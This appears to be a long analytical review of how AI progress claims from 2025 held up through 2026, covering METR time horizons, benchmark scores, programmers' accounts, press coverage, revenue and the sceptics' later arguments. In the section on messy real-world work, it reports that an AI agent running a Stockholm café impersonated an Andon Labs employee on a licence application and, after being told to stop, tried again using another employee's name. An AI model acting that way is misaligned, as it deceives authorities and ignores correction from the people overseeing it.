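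Claude Opus 4.5 changed many programmers' minds, but it only equalled GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier, on the index. Anyone following the index alone would have had no reason to notice the new model. It did much better on METR's software tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimate, 4 hours 49 minutes, as the highest up to that time.

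Epoch AI's index and METR's measurements ranked the models differently because the index averages over many kinds of task. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI used its index to predict time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's corrected measurements put Gemini last of the three. Claude was much better at software than expected from its general score, and Gemini was somewhat worse.

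Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose the most, from 9.9% to 68.8% in six months. Some of this rise would have happened even with steady improvement, because percentages climb fastest in the middle of a test's range. Companies had also begun to advertise their scores on these puzzles, which gave them a reason to train models for the test.

Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. In a February update, 80,000 Hours noted that both companies described their new models as instrumental in their own development. That could mean anything from finding a few bugs in the training software to designing the experiments, so it gives little indication of how much faster the research went. Twelve days after Opus 4.6, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, which matched or beat the larger models on some practical benchmarks at a quarter of the cost.

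### How far Opus 4.6 was ahead

METR first estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. The March correction reduced this to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's software had slightly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long.

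The corrected figure is still fragile. In a note on the correction, METR (2026) describes altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve and raising the estimate.

The author also left out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR had made public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the author suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The true horizon could be lower still if the estimates of how long the tasks take people are wrong.

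Whether progress had sped up depends on these choices. METR's uncorrected figures imply a doubling every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. If one uses 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled only once in six months, close to the old seven-month trend. The choice of tasks similarly affects the result for Opus 4.5. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, METR's uncorrected estimates rose from 138 to 289 minutes on the original tasks, a doubling every 3.4 months, and from 214 to 320 minutes on the revised ones, a doubling every 6.2 months.

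A critic of the measure had already warned against reading too much into such gaps. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original collection took people between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had moved through. That is too few to rank models with similar scores, but it matters less for the overall trend, which rests on many models and on tasks of other lengths.

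### Why agents suddenly seemed useful

Wiblin's explanation, that further training had made mistakes rarer, could account for such a sudden change. Once mistakes are rare enough, handing over a well-specified task is quicker than doing it oneself.

If a task has n steps, any mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, then

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

With 20 steps and 95% success per step, the agent finishes 36% of tasks. With 99% success per step, it finishes 82%.

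Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do such a task by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 25 minutes, for writing the instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the work anyway. The expected time is

25 + (1 − chance of finishing) × 60

With the less reliable agent, the task takes about 64 minutes, slightly longer than doing it by hand. The more reliable one cuts it to 36. An agent starts to save time when it finishes about 42% of tasks, which requires just under 96% success per step. An agent that improved steadily from 94% to 97% over a year would therefore slow the programmer down for most of that year, then become worth using within a month or two.

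This would explain how a steady trend could feel like a revolution, but nobody has shown that it happened. A rise from 95% to 99% is also bigger than it looks, since it removes four-fifths of the mistakes. Real agents can run a program, see that it fails and fix it, so one mistake doesn't always ruin the task. Agents may have become better at recovering from mistakes rather than at avoiding them.

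METR's data fit the simple version of this explanation poorly. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. METR first estimated these horizons for Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. The 80% horizon was also barely longer than GPT-5's 25 minutes, which is odd if the improvement was in reliability. But METR later found that fitting other reasonable curves could double recent models' 80% horizons and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%. With both adjustments at their maximum, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would be about 3.5, so the data are too uncertain to rule out the explanation.

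In its February update, 80,000 Hours also suggested that the models might have crossed a threshold of usefulness, and said it did not know whether the underlying technology was improving faster. Willison (2026) had made a similar point on 4 January, describing small improvements that tip a model across an "invisible capability line". He wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had both crossed that line in November, but GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. *November Inflection* (2026), a retrospective from May, repeats the mistake. This small error suggests that people soon remembered the change as tidier than it was.

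Other causes probably contributed. Anthropic's customers had seen faster progress than the index shows for the industry. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 143.8 in August and Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November, a gain of 6 points in under four months. A programmer who had used Claude all autumn would have noticed a big improvement, even though Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI on the general score. Anthropic and OpenAI had also put much of their reinforcement learning into programming that year.

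Over the holidays, when many people had time to try something new, Claude Code spread quickly among programmers and some people who could not program. It took a while for word to spread that coding agents had improved. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026) quotes Willison's remark, in a May 2026 talk, that "the real news from November was that the coding agents got good".

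Demand for chips rose too. Wiblin reports that by July the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had gone up by half since December, although much better chips were available. This suggests that the excitement affected spending as well as talk, but we can't tell from the price how much of the demand came from coding agents, because companies also train models on these chips.

### What programmers reported

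Andrej Karpathy's change of mind attracted the most attention. In October he had called the work of AI agents slop and said making them work properly would take about a decade. At the end of December, Business Today (2025) reported a post in which he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer". He compared the new tools to alien technology that came without a manual.

Karpathy's explanation changed over the next two months. In the December post, reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), he thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine what had become available "over the last ~year", and he partly blamed himself for not having used tools that already existed. By January, according to The Decoder, he believed that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. On 26 February, in a post quoted by Willison, he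 wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Armin Ronacher's experience does not fit such a sharp break. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) recalls that he was already using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off" in June. Either his work suited the older models or he had learned to manage them sooner than most people. His experience makes Karpathy's first explanation, that much of the benefit had been available for a while, seem more plausible than Karpathy's later one. Karpathy's statements about coding agents are also not a new forecast of AGI. In October he was talking about agents that could replace an employee, which is much harder than finishing a programming task.

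Some of the people who changed their minds had been openly sceptical. In *november-2025-inflection*, a collection of his blog posts, Willison (2026) quotes Max Woolf, a self-described "AI agent coding skeptic". Woolf gave the new models projects he thought would take him months, including rewriting a large machine learning library in another programming language, and they kept succeeding. He complained that he could not say how much better they were than models only months older without sounding like a salesman.

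The computer scientist Donald Knuth, then 88, was surprised when Claude Opus 4.6 solved a mathematical problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

A Google engineer reported that Claude Code took an hour to reproduce a system her team had spent a year exploring. As 80,000 Hours points out, Claude built only a prototype. The team had also spent that year working out what to build, and describing the solution well is often a large part of the work.

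Not all of the accounts were cheerful. In *My personal tipping point* (2026), a programmer who had decided by 19 January that agents were now good at coding found the uncertainty about the profession very unpleasant. In *Back to the starting line*, Manrubia (2025) replied to Karpathy that nobody was behind, because everyone was starting again. He recalled that he had already been amazed by ChatGPT in 2022 and by the gain in productivity in 2023.

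Programmers can also be wrong about how much AI helps them, as METR's trial in early 2025 had shown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up which suggests that newer models do make developers faster, but the result has serious problems. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to do it by hand. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task was no longer a good measure of their speed. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks made the speed-up look smaller than it was. The follow-up gives no reliable figure, but it is better evidence than the testimonials are that claim 3, about usefulness at work, was becoming less true for programmers.

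Marcus was not persuaded. In February the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on X that compared the moment to the weeks before the covid pandemic, and it drew tens of millions of views. Marcus called it hype, objecting that Shumer offered no data on how reliably the new systems could build complex programs and had not told readers that METR's headline figure requires a system to succeed only half the time. Both criticisms were fair, but they do not explain why experienced programmers were refusing to work without AI even for a study.

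80,000 Hours thought that opinion had probably become too pessimistic by October and was now becoming too optimistic, with some of the excitement being self-reinforcing.

### The press changes its story

Press coverage changed in stages. After Gemini 3 Pro came out, journalists wrote less about AI progress hitting a wall and more about competition between AI companies. In early December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Daniel Eth had suggested in August that a better model from a rival might change the coverage in this way.

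Stories about coding agents followed in January. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Claude was taking the AI world by storm. Ars Technica, which in August had asked whether the AI bubble was about to pop, published "Developers say AI coding tools work—and that's precisely what worries them". *MIT Technology Review* had run its series on "hype correction" in December. On 5 February it published an article explaining METR's time horizons and how people misread them, which METR praised as particularly nuanced.

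These outlets had moved on to a new subject, and none of the publications that reported a slowdown in August seems to have formally withdrawn the claim. *The New Yorker* came closest to revisiting it. At the end of December, the same week as Karpathy's post, it published an article by Newport on why AI had not transformed people's lives in 2025. He asked what had happened to the agents that Altman had expected to join the workforce that year. Newport's doubts about AI's usefulness were justified for most of 2025, but in August he had raised a different question, whether the models would get much better.

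### The fall in software shares

By February some investors were worried that AI had become too useful. On 30 January Anthropic released add-ons for Claude Cowork, a version of its agent for office work, including one that could review contracts. On 3 February shares in companies that sell software and professional information fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal research service, lost about 16% in a day. Bloomberg put the total loss at around $285 billion, including falls at financial firms.

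Many of these companies charge customers a monthly fee for each employee who uses a program. If an agent can do the work of several employees, a customer needs fewer subscriptions, and if it can write a good enough replacement for the program, the customer may need none. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that agents run on, called this fear illogical because an agent would use existing software tools rather than rebuild everything. He had a point, since a law firm, for example, pays for a research service partly because it trusts the service's collection of cases, which an agent cannot simply write.

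The add-ons were also fairly simple, and no one had yet shown that customers were cancelling subscriptions because of them. Investors were guessing about profits several years away, as they had been when they sold AI shares in August, but this time they guessed that the technology would work.

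## How the 2025 claims stood up to the events of 2026

By the spring of 2026 few people still claimed that AI had stopped improving, but that change of mood is no better evidence about AI progress than the disappointment with GPT-5 was. Many statements from August to November 2025 were specific enough to compare with later measurements. Some came from people who rejected the stall narrative, and those should be checked too.

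### Test results after GPT-5

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 17 a year of the sixteen months before GPT-5. An older table from Epoch AI allows a rough comparison with the leap people remembered from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In that table, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions scored about 105, though that score is very uncertain, and GPT-4 scored about 126. The rise in the thirteen months after GPT-5 was about four-fifths of that difference.

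METR's time horizons also kept rising, until METR ran out of long enough tasks. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The model's 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. GPT-5's had been 25 minutes, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Horizons are therefore good evidence of progress up to the spring of 2026, but little evidence of it after that.

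When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model in 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

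ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, and the best model at the time scored 0.5%. ARC Prize compares models using its Standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game. With that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. It scored 99.9% the same day with a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context.

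Progress in mathematics also went beyond tests. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, using ordinary written reasoning and no mathematical software. Even so, Wiblin was a little surprised in July that AI hadn't achieved more in the subject. In November a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, alarmed many people in the industry (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Claude and Levent Alpoge. He adds that Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

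### The statements beside the record

| Statement in 2025 | What would count for or against it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport, August: modest gains in the near future, no more large leaps | Whether the ECI kept its earlier pace | It rose 17 points in 13 months, about the earlier pace | Wrong about test scores |
| Marcus, August: scaling as a route to AGI "didn't work" | Whether larger models still brought clear gains, and whether AGI arrived | Mythos, probably a much larger model, brought a jump; its makers do not call it AGI | Doubtful about scaling, not settled about AGI |
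| Marcus, August: few companies find the new models much more useful | What customers pay, and what they earn from AI | Revenue multiplied; the share of firms reporting a profit effect did not rise | Wrong for programming, not settled for firms in general |
| LeCun, August: diminishing returns for models trained on text | Progress of models that learn from text alone | Leading models also learn from images and from reinforcement learning | Not settled |
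| Ord, October: cheap gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking are running out | Whether progress slows once companies cannot raise either much further | No slowdown by September 2026 | Not settled |
| Sacks, August: no rapid take-off | Whether AI greatly speeds up AI research | METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed | Right in 2025, less certain now |
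| Greenblatt, August: time horizons will double about every 170 days | METR's later estimates | They grew faster | Too slow, at least until March 2026 |
| Epoch AI, September: companies will return to larger training runs | The size of later models | Mythos fits, but Anthropic has not published its size | Probably right |

### What the sceptics say now

Newport was partly right about where the gains would come, as they remained largest in mathematics and programming. He was wrong to expect such focused improvements to stay modest.

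By June 2026 Newport was making a different argument. In a *New York Times* piece, quoted at length in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", or publishing frightening reports about products they go on building. If they believe the reports, he argues, they should stop work at once, and if they don't, they are spreading anxiety for money. This question about the companies' honesty would be worth asking however fast the models improved. Newport also calls Anthropic's reports on AI that helps build AI "earnest pseudoscience". Five months later METR, an outside group, broadly confirmed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

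Marcus has changed his account of scaling. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said in a November interview that nobody just makes language models bigger any more. Since late 2023, he says, companies have surrounded them with conventional software, an approach he calls neurosymbolic AI and had recommended in 2022. He accuses the companies of hiding this because a simple story attracts investors. This account is hard to reconcile with what he said about GPT-5, because if companies had stopped relying on scale alone in late 2023, a model from August 2025 could not show that scale alone had failed.

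He has a point about the surrounding software. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, the software around its model, which runs to more than 500,000 lines. A study from two universities estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. Line counts don't measure how much each part contributes, but the ARC-AGI-3 results give some indication. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points in a day. With the Standard harness, though, the best score was already 62 points higher than in March, and most of that rise presumably came from better models.

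In November 2026, OpenAI also published data missing from the 2025 argument about pretraining, showing how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time. Perplexity is another way of stating a model's loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for coordinating a slowdown, which would make little sense if pretraining had stopped mattering. But better data or model design can also lower perplexity, so the improvement does not show that extra compute helped as much as the scaling law predicts.

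LeCun's claim is harder to test. In September 2026 he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute him, because he says the models lack knowledge of the physical world, which mathematics doesn't require.

Ord's argument may still prove correct. Companies kept improving their models for a year after he warned that the easy gains were running out, but in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum he forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which is consistent with steady progress in 2026.

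### What the defenders got wrong

Most people who disputed the stall narrative in August 2025 were right about the main point, but their numbers were often poor. At Greenblatt's rate, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks would have grown to about nine hours by the end of March 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos was at least 16. Greenblatt then expected AI research to speed up by only 15 to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

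The speed-up now looks larger, though by how much is uncertain. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

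Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold the details, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement.

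Anthropic's staff gave much more dramatic answers. On average, users of its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

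Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, is the most prominent sceptic about acceleration. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI had become more capable but was not improving any faster. The public ECI figures support him, since the frontier's pace of about 16 points a year is no faster than it was before GPT-5. He also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. Its best model was 6 points behind GPT-5 in August 2025. If Anthropic drew level over a year in which the frontier rose by 16 points, it would gain 22 points, about 40% more than the frontier.

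Catching up is therefore a plausible explanation for part of METR's figure. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

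Mowshowitz replies that the public models show only part of the change. He accepts that, from those models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress then returned to its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Some of them had finished training only weeks before METR left, so their public releases should soon show whether he is right.

Even a real doubling would not settle the question of take-off. METR found that people were still directing the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. But METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Within two days of GPT-5's release, Sacks had declared that the predictions of a take-off were wrong, which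 now looks premature.

### Work without an answer key

Many defenders also treated progress on clean tasks as a guide to progress on whole jobs. Evidence from 2026 shows that the two can differ greatly.

The models became excellent at well-defined office tasks. GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, has tasks from 44 professions, written by people with long experience in them. At launch, the best models beat the human answers about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, when graders compared human answers with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, they preferred the human answer less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI systems, which may like AI answers more than people do, although AI graders had preferred the human answers the year before.

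The results were much weaker when a model had to decide for itself what needed doing. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Models finished with about $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Some recent models did worse than older ones because their developers had trained them to be more ethical, so they avoided cut-throat tactics. Their scores therefore understate how well they can plan.

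AI Village, a project in which groups of models organise real events and campaigns, has achieved little in more than a year. The models raised $2,000 for charity and drew 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. The models no longer lose track of what they are doing as they once did, but they spend too much time planning.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put models in charge of real businesses. Mona, the agent that runs its café in Stockholm, hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for an application to the police, forgot to place orders, which left the café without coffee or food, and bought 120 eggs although the café has no way to cook them. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it pretended to be an Andon Labs employee, and after someone told it to stop, it tried again with another employee's name. After about three months,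 a shop in San Francisco run by an agent based on Claude had spent $30,000 of its original $94,000, mostly on rent.

A fair comparison for these losses is with those of new human businesses, many of which also fail. The café and the shop did open and serve customers, which would have been hard to imagine with the agents of early 2025. But Wiblin considers the losses the year's main evidence that AGI will arrive later. Results from AA-Briefcase, a newer test that gives models a month's worth of disorganised office work, also support this view. Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. There is no common scale for clean and messy work, so nobody can say whether the gap in performance between them is closing.

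OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own employees give it. Naam calculates from these data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates based on benchmarks were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

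Much of that gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a program. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast, which would cut the gap from a factor of 33 to 3.3. At one doubling every four months, the remaining gap would take about seven months to close.

His evidence about growth is more serious. OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But employees may have changed what they asked agents to do. Suppose they gave an agent ten well-defined repairs in June and it completed nine. By October they trust it more and add ten vague design jobs, of which it completes five. Its success rate falls from 90% to 70%, although it now does more useful work. If the mix of tasks at OpenAI stayed the same, however, benchmarks have greatly exaggerated recent progress in AI's ability to do AI research.

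A model can also become more intelligent without becoming more useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in late 2026, to be more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

### Revenue without reported profits

Customers nevertheless paid far more for AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, and Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both Anthropic figures are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so they are well above what a fast-growing company earns in a year. Even so, they are hard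 to reconcile with the suggestion that the new models were hardly more useful than the old ones.

Companies buying AI were slower to report a return. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share gives no sign that the benefits were spreading to more firms, though it would not show whether firms already benefiting had gained more.

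Much of the adoption was shallow too. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but the share using agents was under 10% in almost every part of the business. The article attributes this to slow reorganisation and compares AI with electricity, which existed long before factories were redesigned to use it. This explains how models could improve quickly while profits did not. But it could also account for any disappointing result, so it is not much use as a forecast without a deadline for profits to improve.

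The developers were losing money. OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 but might spend $45 billion more cash than it took in, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, with only 27% going to serve paying customers and the rest to training, research, free users and other uses. A company can therefore make a profit on each answer and still lose money overall, because it must keep training better models to keep its customers.

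### The stall claims of late 2026

Marcus now centres his case on profit. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that companies using similar methods and data will undercut one another until little profit remains. He allows that the models may be improving but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed finally to have popped.

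Share prices fell sharply that November, but partly for reasons unrelated to the technology. Nvidia had lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and investors feared that his interim replacement would stop financing the firms that buy its chips. Mowshowitz reports that by Thanksgiving the fall had led President Trump to intervene and reinstate Huang. Like the fall in August 2025, this one is weak evidence of what models can do.

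On 10 November, Stanford's long-running AI100 study made a new version of the claim, reporting that scaling was reaching its limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Five days earlier, METR had published the opposite impression from a visit to Anthropic. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it was not confident of this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the visit.

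The next year may not settle the disagreement cleanly, because some companies now want to slow down. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed slowing development of the most advanced models for safety reasons. If scores level off in 2027, it will be hard to tell from the scores alone whether the companies reached a technical limit or chose to wait.
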